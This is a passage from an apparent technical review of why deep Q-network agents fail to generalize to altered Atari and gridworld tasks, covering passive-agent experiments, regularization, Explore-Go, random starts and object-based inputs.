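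For example, suppose a maze has a junction where turning left is worth 5 and turning right is worth 1, and the active agent almost always turns left. Both networks learn a value near 5 for left. If the passive network's estimate for right happens to be 6, the passive agent will turn right whenever it plays, but the shared data will rarely include the right turns needed to correct that estimate. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would turn right, collect 1 and lower its estimate.

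Ostrovski and colleagues then tested whether the problem came from the way Q-learning builds its targets out of its own estimates. They gave the passive network (*P*) the same targets as the active one (*A*):

$$Q_P(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \bar Q_A\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

Here $\bar Q_A$ is the active agent's target network. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. Errors in the targets therefore worsen the problem but are not its main cause.

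In a stricter test, the researchers copied a trained agent, stopped the original from learning, and kept training the copy on the original's play. The copy began with identical weights and an excellent policy, but its play soon collapsed in most of the games shown. Ordinary passive agents also got worse with more training on the same data, so their problem was not too little training. Data about other actions helped. Passive agents did better when the active agent explored more, and when 10 to 20% of their data came from their own play. The gap between passive and active agents disappeared when that share reached half. Sticky actions made no substantial difference, because they do not introduce actions that the active agent would otherwise avoid.

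One variation of the experiment helps show whether the failure lies in the features or in the values computed from them. When the passive network shared the active network's first four layers and trained only its output layer, it played as well as the active agent. Passive data was therefore enough to fit the final values once the features had been learned through active play. When most of its layers were free to change, the passive network could match the values in the data and still generalize wrongly to everything else. This result shows that the shared features suffice for the ordinary game, but they may not suffice for an altered one, because they developed to serve the active agent's own value estimates.

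These experiments, most of which used at least five training runs, are strong evidence that a Q-network can be accurate about the actions in its data and badly wrong about neighbouring ones. An Amidar agent on an unreachable board has a similar problem, because its training never corrected its estimates there and a single overrated action is enough to trap it. The comparison is not exact, since the Amidar agent did correct its mistakes along its usual route. The lack of correction explains how large errors can persist outside that route, but not why a filled segment in particular should produce them.

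### Loops in a gridworld

How an agent turns its values into actions can make a small error much more damaging. Charniak says the Amidar agent never leaves its starting position because it keeps trying to move into a neighbouring wall. His own Q-learning agents got stuck in a similar way on boards where the goal had moved.

In almost all of the test games, the agent got stuck in a loop. Moving up had the highest Q-value at one square, and moving down had the highest at the square above it. Because both the game and the choice of action were deterministic, these two slightly wrong rankings kept the agent going back and forth until the game ended at 100 moves.

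REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method in the comparison, completed more of the test games. It samples each action from a set of probabilities, so it eventually leaves a loop. Charniak concludes that policy-gradient methods are clearly the better basis for research on generalization. But he reports in a footnote that the Q-learning agents did much better on new boards when he let them choose actions probabilistically too. He set this variant aside because it also behaved oddly in ways he could not diagnose. Much of the difference between the methods may therefore come from how the agents choose actions rather than from what they learned.

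An agent moving at random would also have finished most games within the limit, because it can stand on only 25 squares and a random walk between two of them takes about 56 moves on average. Both trained agents did worse, presumably because they had learned to head for places where the goal used to be. REINFORCE still gave 12 to 18% of its probability to obviously bad moves, such as walking into an adjacent wall, compared with about 22% before training.

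The gridworld is therefore weak evidence that DQNs generalize badly because they learn values. Halvagal and colleagues report the opposite ranking on selected Atari games, where agents whose features followed the structure of the task transferred better than agents whose features followed the choice of action. PPO usually failed about as badly as DQN on Blüml and colleagues' altered Atari games.

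## Changing the training to see whether the failure goes away

Researchers can also look for the cause of a failure by training the agent differently and repeating the test. If a DQN trained on more varied play handles a filled segment, the original agent probably lacked suitable data. If a smaller network or a different kind of input also helps, the data can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have tried all three changes, though only the earliest of these experiments used filled segments in Amidar.

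### Shorter training, smaller networks and random starts in Amidar

Witty and colleagues adapted their changes from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. A classifier that has overfitted to its examples often does better on new ones if it has fewer weights or trains on a wider range of examples. The researchers made comparable changes to a DQN and tested each variant on the same altered boards as the baseline agent.

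| Change | Details | Effect on altered boards |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter training | Copies saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions | Slightly better than the fully trained agent |
| Smaller fully connected layers | 256 units instead of 512 | Largest gain among the smaller networks |
| Fewer layers | Last convolutional layer removed | Some gain, mainly after changes to enemies |
| Fewer channels | Half as many in each convolutional layer | No gain reported |
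| Random starts | 30 or 50 random actions before each training episode | With 50, almost twice the reward |

Longer training raised the reward in the normal game but slightly lowered it on altered boards, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The cause of the drop is hard to identify. A replay memory of a million experiences holds only the last 2% of a run of 50 million actions, so by the end it contains little except the late policy's play. The fully trained network has had more updates than the early copies, but its recent data is probably also narrower, and either difference could have caused the drop.

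The gain from smaller fully connected layers is consistent with their structure and size. They have separate weights for each position on the screen and hold most of the network's weights, so halving them removes nearly half of the total. The gain from removing a convolutional layer is harder to attribute to size, because the last convolutional layer in the 2015 design has only about 37,000 of the network's 1.7 million weights, and a network without it could memorize just as much.

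Random starts helped most. The agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions beat the baseline agent in every condition, and earned nearly twice the baseline's reward after human starts and all five interventions. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small disturbance. Fifty actions take a little over three seconds, and on a straight stretch of the grid they would typically leave the player four or five moves from where it began. However, the player is in a slightly different place each time the agent takes over, while the enemies follow the same schedule. The agent can no longer rely on one exact series of screens, and has to learn what to do when it is a little ahead of or behind the enemies.

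This is very similar to an experimenter shifting an enemy by up to 20 steps, and on that test the agent came close to the benchmark of 74%. It stayed much further from the benchmark on the boards where the baseline agent had lost the most reward. In the published example with one filled segment, the baseline kept about 10% of its reward. If that example is typical, doubling the reward gives about 20%, while the benchmark agent reached 77%. With the player moved, the benchmark was 90%, and the baseline agent had often scored nothing.

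Witty and colleagues describe the effects of all these changes as "minor and sometimes counterintuitive", yet they also conclude that more varied experience produces more general policies. Both descriptions are fair, since a reward can double and still be low. However, each variant was trained only once, so a lucky training run could explain an improvement in every condition, even though a lucky choice of test boards is unlikely to explain it.

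### Dropout and weight decay

Farebrother and colleagues tried two more remedies from supervised learning, using game modes that the original programmers had written. In the ALE, 48 games have more than one combination of mode and difficulty, for a total of 414 combinations. The programmers made these variations to entertain people, not to make a neural network fail. The researchers still had to choose which combinations to use, and they took 13 from four games.

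They trained five DQNs on the default version of each game for 50 million frames, with sticky actions, and then tested them on the other versions without further training. Half of the experiment used plain DQNs. The other half added weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training so that the network can't depend on just a few of them. The dropout rate was 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the fully connected layer. With weight decay, training minimizes

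$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

where θ⁻ stands for the weights of the target network. The second term is the ordinary DQN error, and λ, here 0.0001, sets the strength of the penalty.

The table compares both kinds of agent with a DQN trained on the test mode itself. It also includes a "best action" score, which appears to be what an agent earns by repeating the most useful action throughout the game. In HERO, the player goes through a mine to rescue a trapped miner.

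| Test mode | Best single action | Plain DQN | With dropout and weight decay | Trained on this mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 4.2 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Freeway: cars vary their speed | 7.5 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| HERO: game starts at level 5 | 75.8 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 |
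| HERO: game starts at level 10 | 12.0 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 326.1 |
| Breakout: invisible bricks | 1.8 | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 192.6 | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields, wider ship | 180.9 | 140.4 | 146.0 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders: invisible aliens | 174.6 | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 |

The plain DQNs transferred badly in most modes. They transferred best in Breakout, where the agent's average score fell from 72.5 in the default game to 43.4 when it could no longer see the bricks. The drop was presumably smaller there because returning the ball only requires seeing the ball and the paddle.

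Freeway showed the clearest overfitting. Farebrother and colleagues tested the network every 500,000 frames during training. In the two modes with heavier traffic, the scores rose at first and then fell while the agent kept refining its play in the default game. The pattern matches the Amidar checkpoints but is more pronounced, and the scores are averaged over five runs. In the mode where cars vary their speed, the score levelled off instead, and the more complicated games had no clear peak.

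Dropout and weight decay together raised the average score in seven of the nine test modes, but some of these gains are weak evidence of better generalization. In the two Freeway modes with heavier traffic, the regularized agents scored 5.8 and 4.4, but an agent that only pressed "up" would apparently have scored 5.0 and 4.2. In the default game, the plain DQN scored 31.4, the regularized one 25.9, and the best single action 23.0. Regularization may just have produced agents that walk forward more often and react less to the cars. The score of 20.6 with varying car speeds is better evidence, since it is far above what repeating one action earns in that mode. In Space Invaders with invisible aliens, the gain could be chance because the five runs differed so much (a standard deviation of 258 around a mean of 290).

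Regularization also reduced the Breakout score in the default game by more than half, to 34.1, at least after 50 million frames.

Farebrother and colleagues concluded that regularization wasn't enough to make a policy work across modes, and that it helped mainly when training continued. They started from the trained weights and trained for another 50 million frames in each new mode. Regularized weights led to a higher average score than unregularized ones in all nine modes. In HERO from level 5, the average was 4,105 with regularization and 497 without.

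They also kept only some of the regularized layers and gave the others new random weights before continuing training. In Space Invaders with moving shields, keeping just the three convolutional layers led to 998 points, close to the 1,034 from keeping the whole network and well above the 754 from training from scratch. The early layers evidently contained something reusable. In Freeway with heavier traffic, keeping just those layers led to 0.7 points, compared with 25.4 from keeping the whole network. A simple explanation is that rewards in this mode are very rare, and an agent that already favours "up" reaches them sooner. The researchers suggest this explanation for the weights trained without regularization.

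These results suggest that some of the failure comes from a network fitting one version of a game too closely. But dropout and weight decay add no information about other versions. A network trained only on cars that move at a constant speed can't learn from weight decay that a car's speed may change.

### DQN on games with generated levels

Training the agent on many versions of a game does add that information. Ehrenberg, Kirk and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation*, trained DQNs on Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels. Most earlier work on such games had used algorithms like PPO, which learn only from data collected by the current policy.

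They found that some popular additions to DQN that had improved its scores in the ALE did not do so in Procgen. They infer that some research has overfitted to tasks with little variety. This can happen when researchers keep whichever methods raise scores on fixed games, since some of those methods may mainly help an agent perfect its play in a game that never changes. The results on the original Amidar fit this explanation, because double Q-learning and the dueling architecture improved the DQN's ordinary score but not its score from human starts.

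The study therefore suggests that training on varied levels won't necessarily fix the failure. The learning algorithm also has to make good use of those levels, and a DQN tuned on fixed games may not.

### Why irrelevant states can help

An Amidar agent has only one level to train on, but it could still see states in that level that its own route misses. Weltevrede and colleagues investigated whether training on such extra states helps an agent in states it could never have reached in training, and they use a small example to explain why it might.

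The agent stands at one of the four ends of a cross and has to reach the centre. It can also move to a neighbouring end. Each of the four training versions has its own background colour and starting position. The colours below are arbitrary.

| Background | Starting position | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Top | Down |
| Red | Right | Left |
| Yellow | Left | Right |
| Purple | Bottom | Up |

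An agent that plays well goes straight to the centre every time, so if it has stopped exploring, it trains on only these four situations. Choosing the move by position then works as well as choosing it by colour, and the rewards don't favour the correct rule. The colour rule is useless on a white background, which never occurs in training.

If the agent also visits the other three ends on every background, it trains on 16 combinations instead of four. On blue, the best move is now "down" at the top, "left" on the right, "right" on the left and "up" at the bottom. Position still predicts the best move but colour no longer does, so the network is much more likely to learn the rule that also works on white.

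The extra situations are irrelevant to the training score because a good player never needs to visit them. They are all reachable, unlike the white board. Weltevrede and colleagues compare them to data augmentation, which trains an image classifier on altered copies of its pictures. The agent sees the same decision several times with different irrelevant details. Any benefit on a white board depends on the network's shared weights. A lookup table would gain nothing there, because its entries are independent of one another.

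In tests of the example using PPO agents and 100 random seeds, ordinary agents learned all four training versions perfectly but failed on the white version. Agents that trained from more positions also succeeded on the white version.

### Random transitions and exploratory starts

The Four Rooms experiments trained a DQN agent to reach a goal in a small grid of four connected rooms. The agent trained on 200 versions that differed in the doorways, the goal, and the agent's starting position and direction. The researchers then tested it on 200 others, all unreachable from the training versions. The grid is small enough to calculate the correct value of every state, so they could measure the network's value error directly instead of estimating it from play.

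The first change added a small proportion of random transitions to the replay memory. Each transition records the result of taking an action in some state of a training version, including states off the agent's usual path. The training score hardly changed and the test score rose slightly, as expected from the colour example. But the average value error over all states of the training versions also rose.

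The error rises because Q-learning builds its targets from the network's own estimates. Suppose a random transition leads from square A to square B, where the best possible value is 0.8. The agent seldom plays from B, and the network estimates B's value at 0.3. With γ at 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for A is then about 0.30 instead of 0.79. Nothing corrects this error until the agent plays on from B. The passive agents of Ostrovski and colleagues had a similar problem with actions missing from their data.

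In the colour example, a few wrong answers would still weaken the link between colour and move. But the network might have to memorize particular combinations of colour and position to fit them, which could make it perform worse on a new background.

Weltevrede and colleagues' own method, Explore-Go, is meant to provide the extra states without the bad targets:

1. At the start of each training episode, draw a number of steps *k* at random between 0 and a maximum *K*.
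2. Explore for *k* steps, ignoring the game's rewards and looking for unfamiliar states.
3. Let the agent play from wherever this ends, as though the episode had begun there.
4. Train the agent only on the experience from step 3.

If the exploration ends at B, the agent continues with its own policy. It tries the move it rates highest and, if that rating was wrong, gets the evidence to correct it.

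Averaged over 20 seeds, the DQN with Explore-Go did clearly better on the unreachable floor plans than either the plain DQN or the one with random transitions, and its value error was lower. The exploration steps counted toward the training budget, so the agent did better despite training on less experience.

More exploration alone didn't work as well as Explore-Go. The researchers raised the plain DQN's exploration bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 and, separately, ran parallel copies of the agent that explored to different degrees throughout training. Both changes covered more of the possible states and actions but left larger value errors and lower test scores than Explore-Go. This is good evidence that variety isn't the only thing that matters. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't quite prove that accurate values account for the difference, because Explore-Go also changes where episodes begin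 and how often each state appears in the data.

Eight years earlier, the Amidar agent with 50 random starting actions used a cruder version of the same idea, playing on from the states those actions produced. Explore-Go may explain why those states, all of them reachable, helped the agent on unreachable boards.

It also suggests that longer exploration in Amidar would help more with filled segments than with a missing enemy. In ordinary training, the pattern of filled segments is tied to the agent's route, much as the background colour is tied to the starting position. Several hundred exploratory steps would fill the segments in many different orders and weaken that link. They could not change how the enemies are arranged relative to one another, because all five follow the same timetable whatever the player does. An enemy might also catch the exploring player before the agent took over.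 This remains a prediction, because Weltevrede and colleagues did not test any Atari games and most of their tasks consist of reaching a goal.

### Objects instead of pixels

The agent's input can also cause the failure. A DQN has to learn to recognize an enemy from a small shape in 84 by 84 grey pixels, and it trains only on the shapes and brightness levels of one game. Researchers can remove this step by giving the agent the objects' positions.

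The 2025 study of simplified games by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues found that pixel-based agents failed after many small changes. It also tested agents with object-based inputs. Changes of colour had little effect on these agents, but changes to gameplay still hurt them. The colour result is partly due to the input format. If the input gives only the type and position of each object, recolouring a car doesn't change it. Stopping the car does, and the agent has no more experience of stationary cars than a pixel-based agent has.

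Object channels are a less drastic change. Each channel is a map of one type of object, with ones where such an object is and zeros elsewhere, so the usual convolutional network can process it. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, report that object channels substantially improved performance on altered Atari games without further training, while scores in the original games remained competitive. They also found that adding the channels to the ordinary pixels made agents more robust than using pixels alone.

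An older result suggests some caution, because in Kansky and colleagues' Breakout tests, extra object channels increased A3C's average score when the paddle was moved up but not when a wall was added in the middle of the screen. However, that agent had trained only briefly. A map of objects also doesn't show which relations between them matter.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the input expresses those relations. Object-based agents usually receive each position as coordinates on the screen. The researchers instead subtracted the player's position from every object's position:

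$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{player}}$$

In Asterix, if the player is at (1, 0), given as row and column, and a cauldron worth collecting is at (1, 5), the difference is (0, 5). If the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron at (3, 9), all the screen coordinates have changed, but the difference is still (0, 5). The right move is the same in both cases, so an agent with relative positions needs to learn it only once, while one with screen coordinates may have to learn it separately for every row. The researchers treat velocities the same way.

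They trained PPO agents on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames, with five seeds, and gave the agents object positions read from the console's memory. The figures below are interquartile means of human-normalized scores in the original games.

| Network | Pixels | Screen coordinates | Positions relative to the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.69 | – | – |
| Simple fully connected | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |
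| Transformer | – | 0.54 | 1.10 |

A transformer is a network that weighs the relations between all the items in its input. It did worse than the pixel-based agent when given screen coordinates, even though it received perfect information about the objects. This may be partly because the pixel-based agent's convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole screen, whereas a list of coordinates has no such built-in sharing. The same transformer scored twice as high when given relative positions instead.

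The transformer given relative positions also performed better when the researchers altered the games with HackAtari, losing 4% of its performance compared with 30% for the one given screen coordinates. Both agents had the same architecture and training settings, so the difference must come from how the input represents positions.

These percentages can understate a loss of skill, though, because they are measured from the lowest possible score rather than from the score random play earns. An average over many variations can also hide a few complete failures.

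None of these agents was a DQN, and none had to find the objects on the screen. The researchers also chose to express positions relative to the player, which in effect told the agents something about the game. Charniak's gridworld agents benefited from the same kind of help when he centred the view on the agent.

### Data, network or input

For Amidar, the best evidence comes from the benchmark agents. Witty and colleagues trained them to show how much reward was available, but they also test what different training data can do. The DQNs trained on filled segments and moved players used the same pixel input as the baseline agent and earned most of its normal reward.

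The agents probably didn't memorize the boards. There are about 2.4 million ways to fill up to four segments, so even 100,000 training episodes, each with a new board, would cover only about 4% of them. If each episode did use a new board, most of the test boards with three or four filled segments must have been new to the benchmark agent, which still played reasonably well. So a DQN can learn to handle filled segments from these pixels with this network, but the baseline agent's training data didn't require it to.

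That makes the data the most likely cause of the Amidar failure, but the network and the input may also contribute. Many rules are consistent with ordinary Amidar play, just as many are with the four coloured backgrounds, and the agent's design influences which of them it learns. Using relative positions as input rules out some bad rules before training, so the agent needs less varied data. Limiting the network with dropout, weight decay or fewer units makes overfitting harder but doesn't favour any particular rule, which may be why the gains were smaller and less consistent.

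If training includes boards with filled segments, the agent can reach such boards during training, and good play on them no longer shows extrapolation. The benchmark agents show that a DQN can learn to handle these boards, but not that it will do so after training on the ordinary game. To test that, researchers would have to train from the ordinary starting board, add long exploratory starts or object channels, and fill a segment only after training. None of these studies did so with a DQN.
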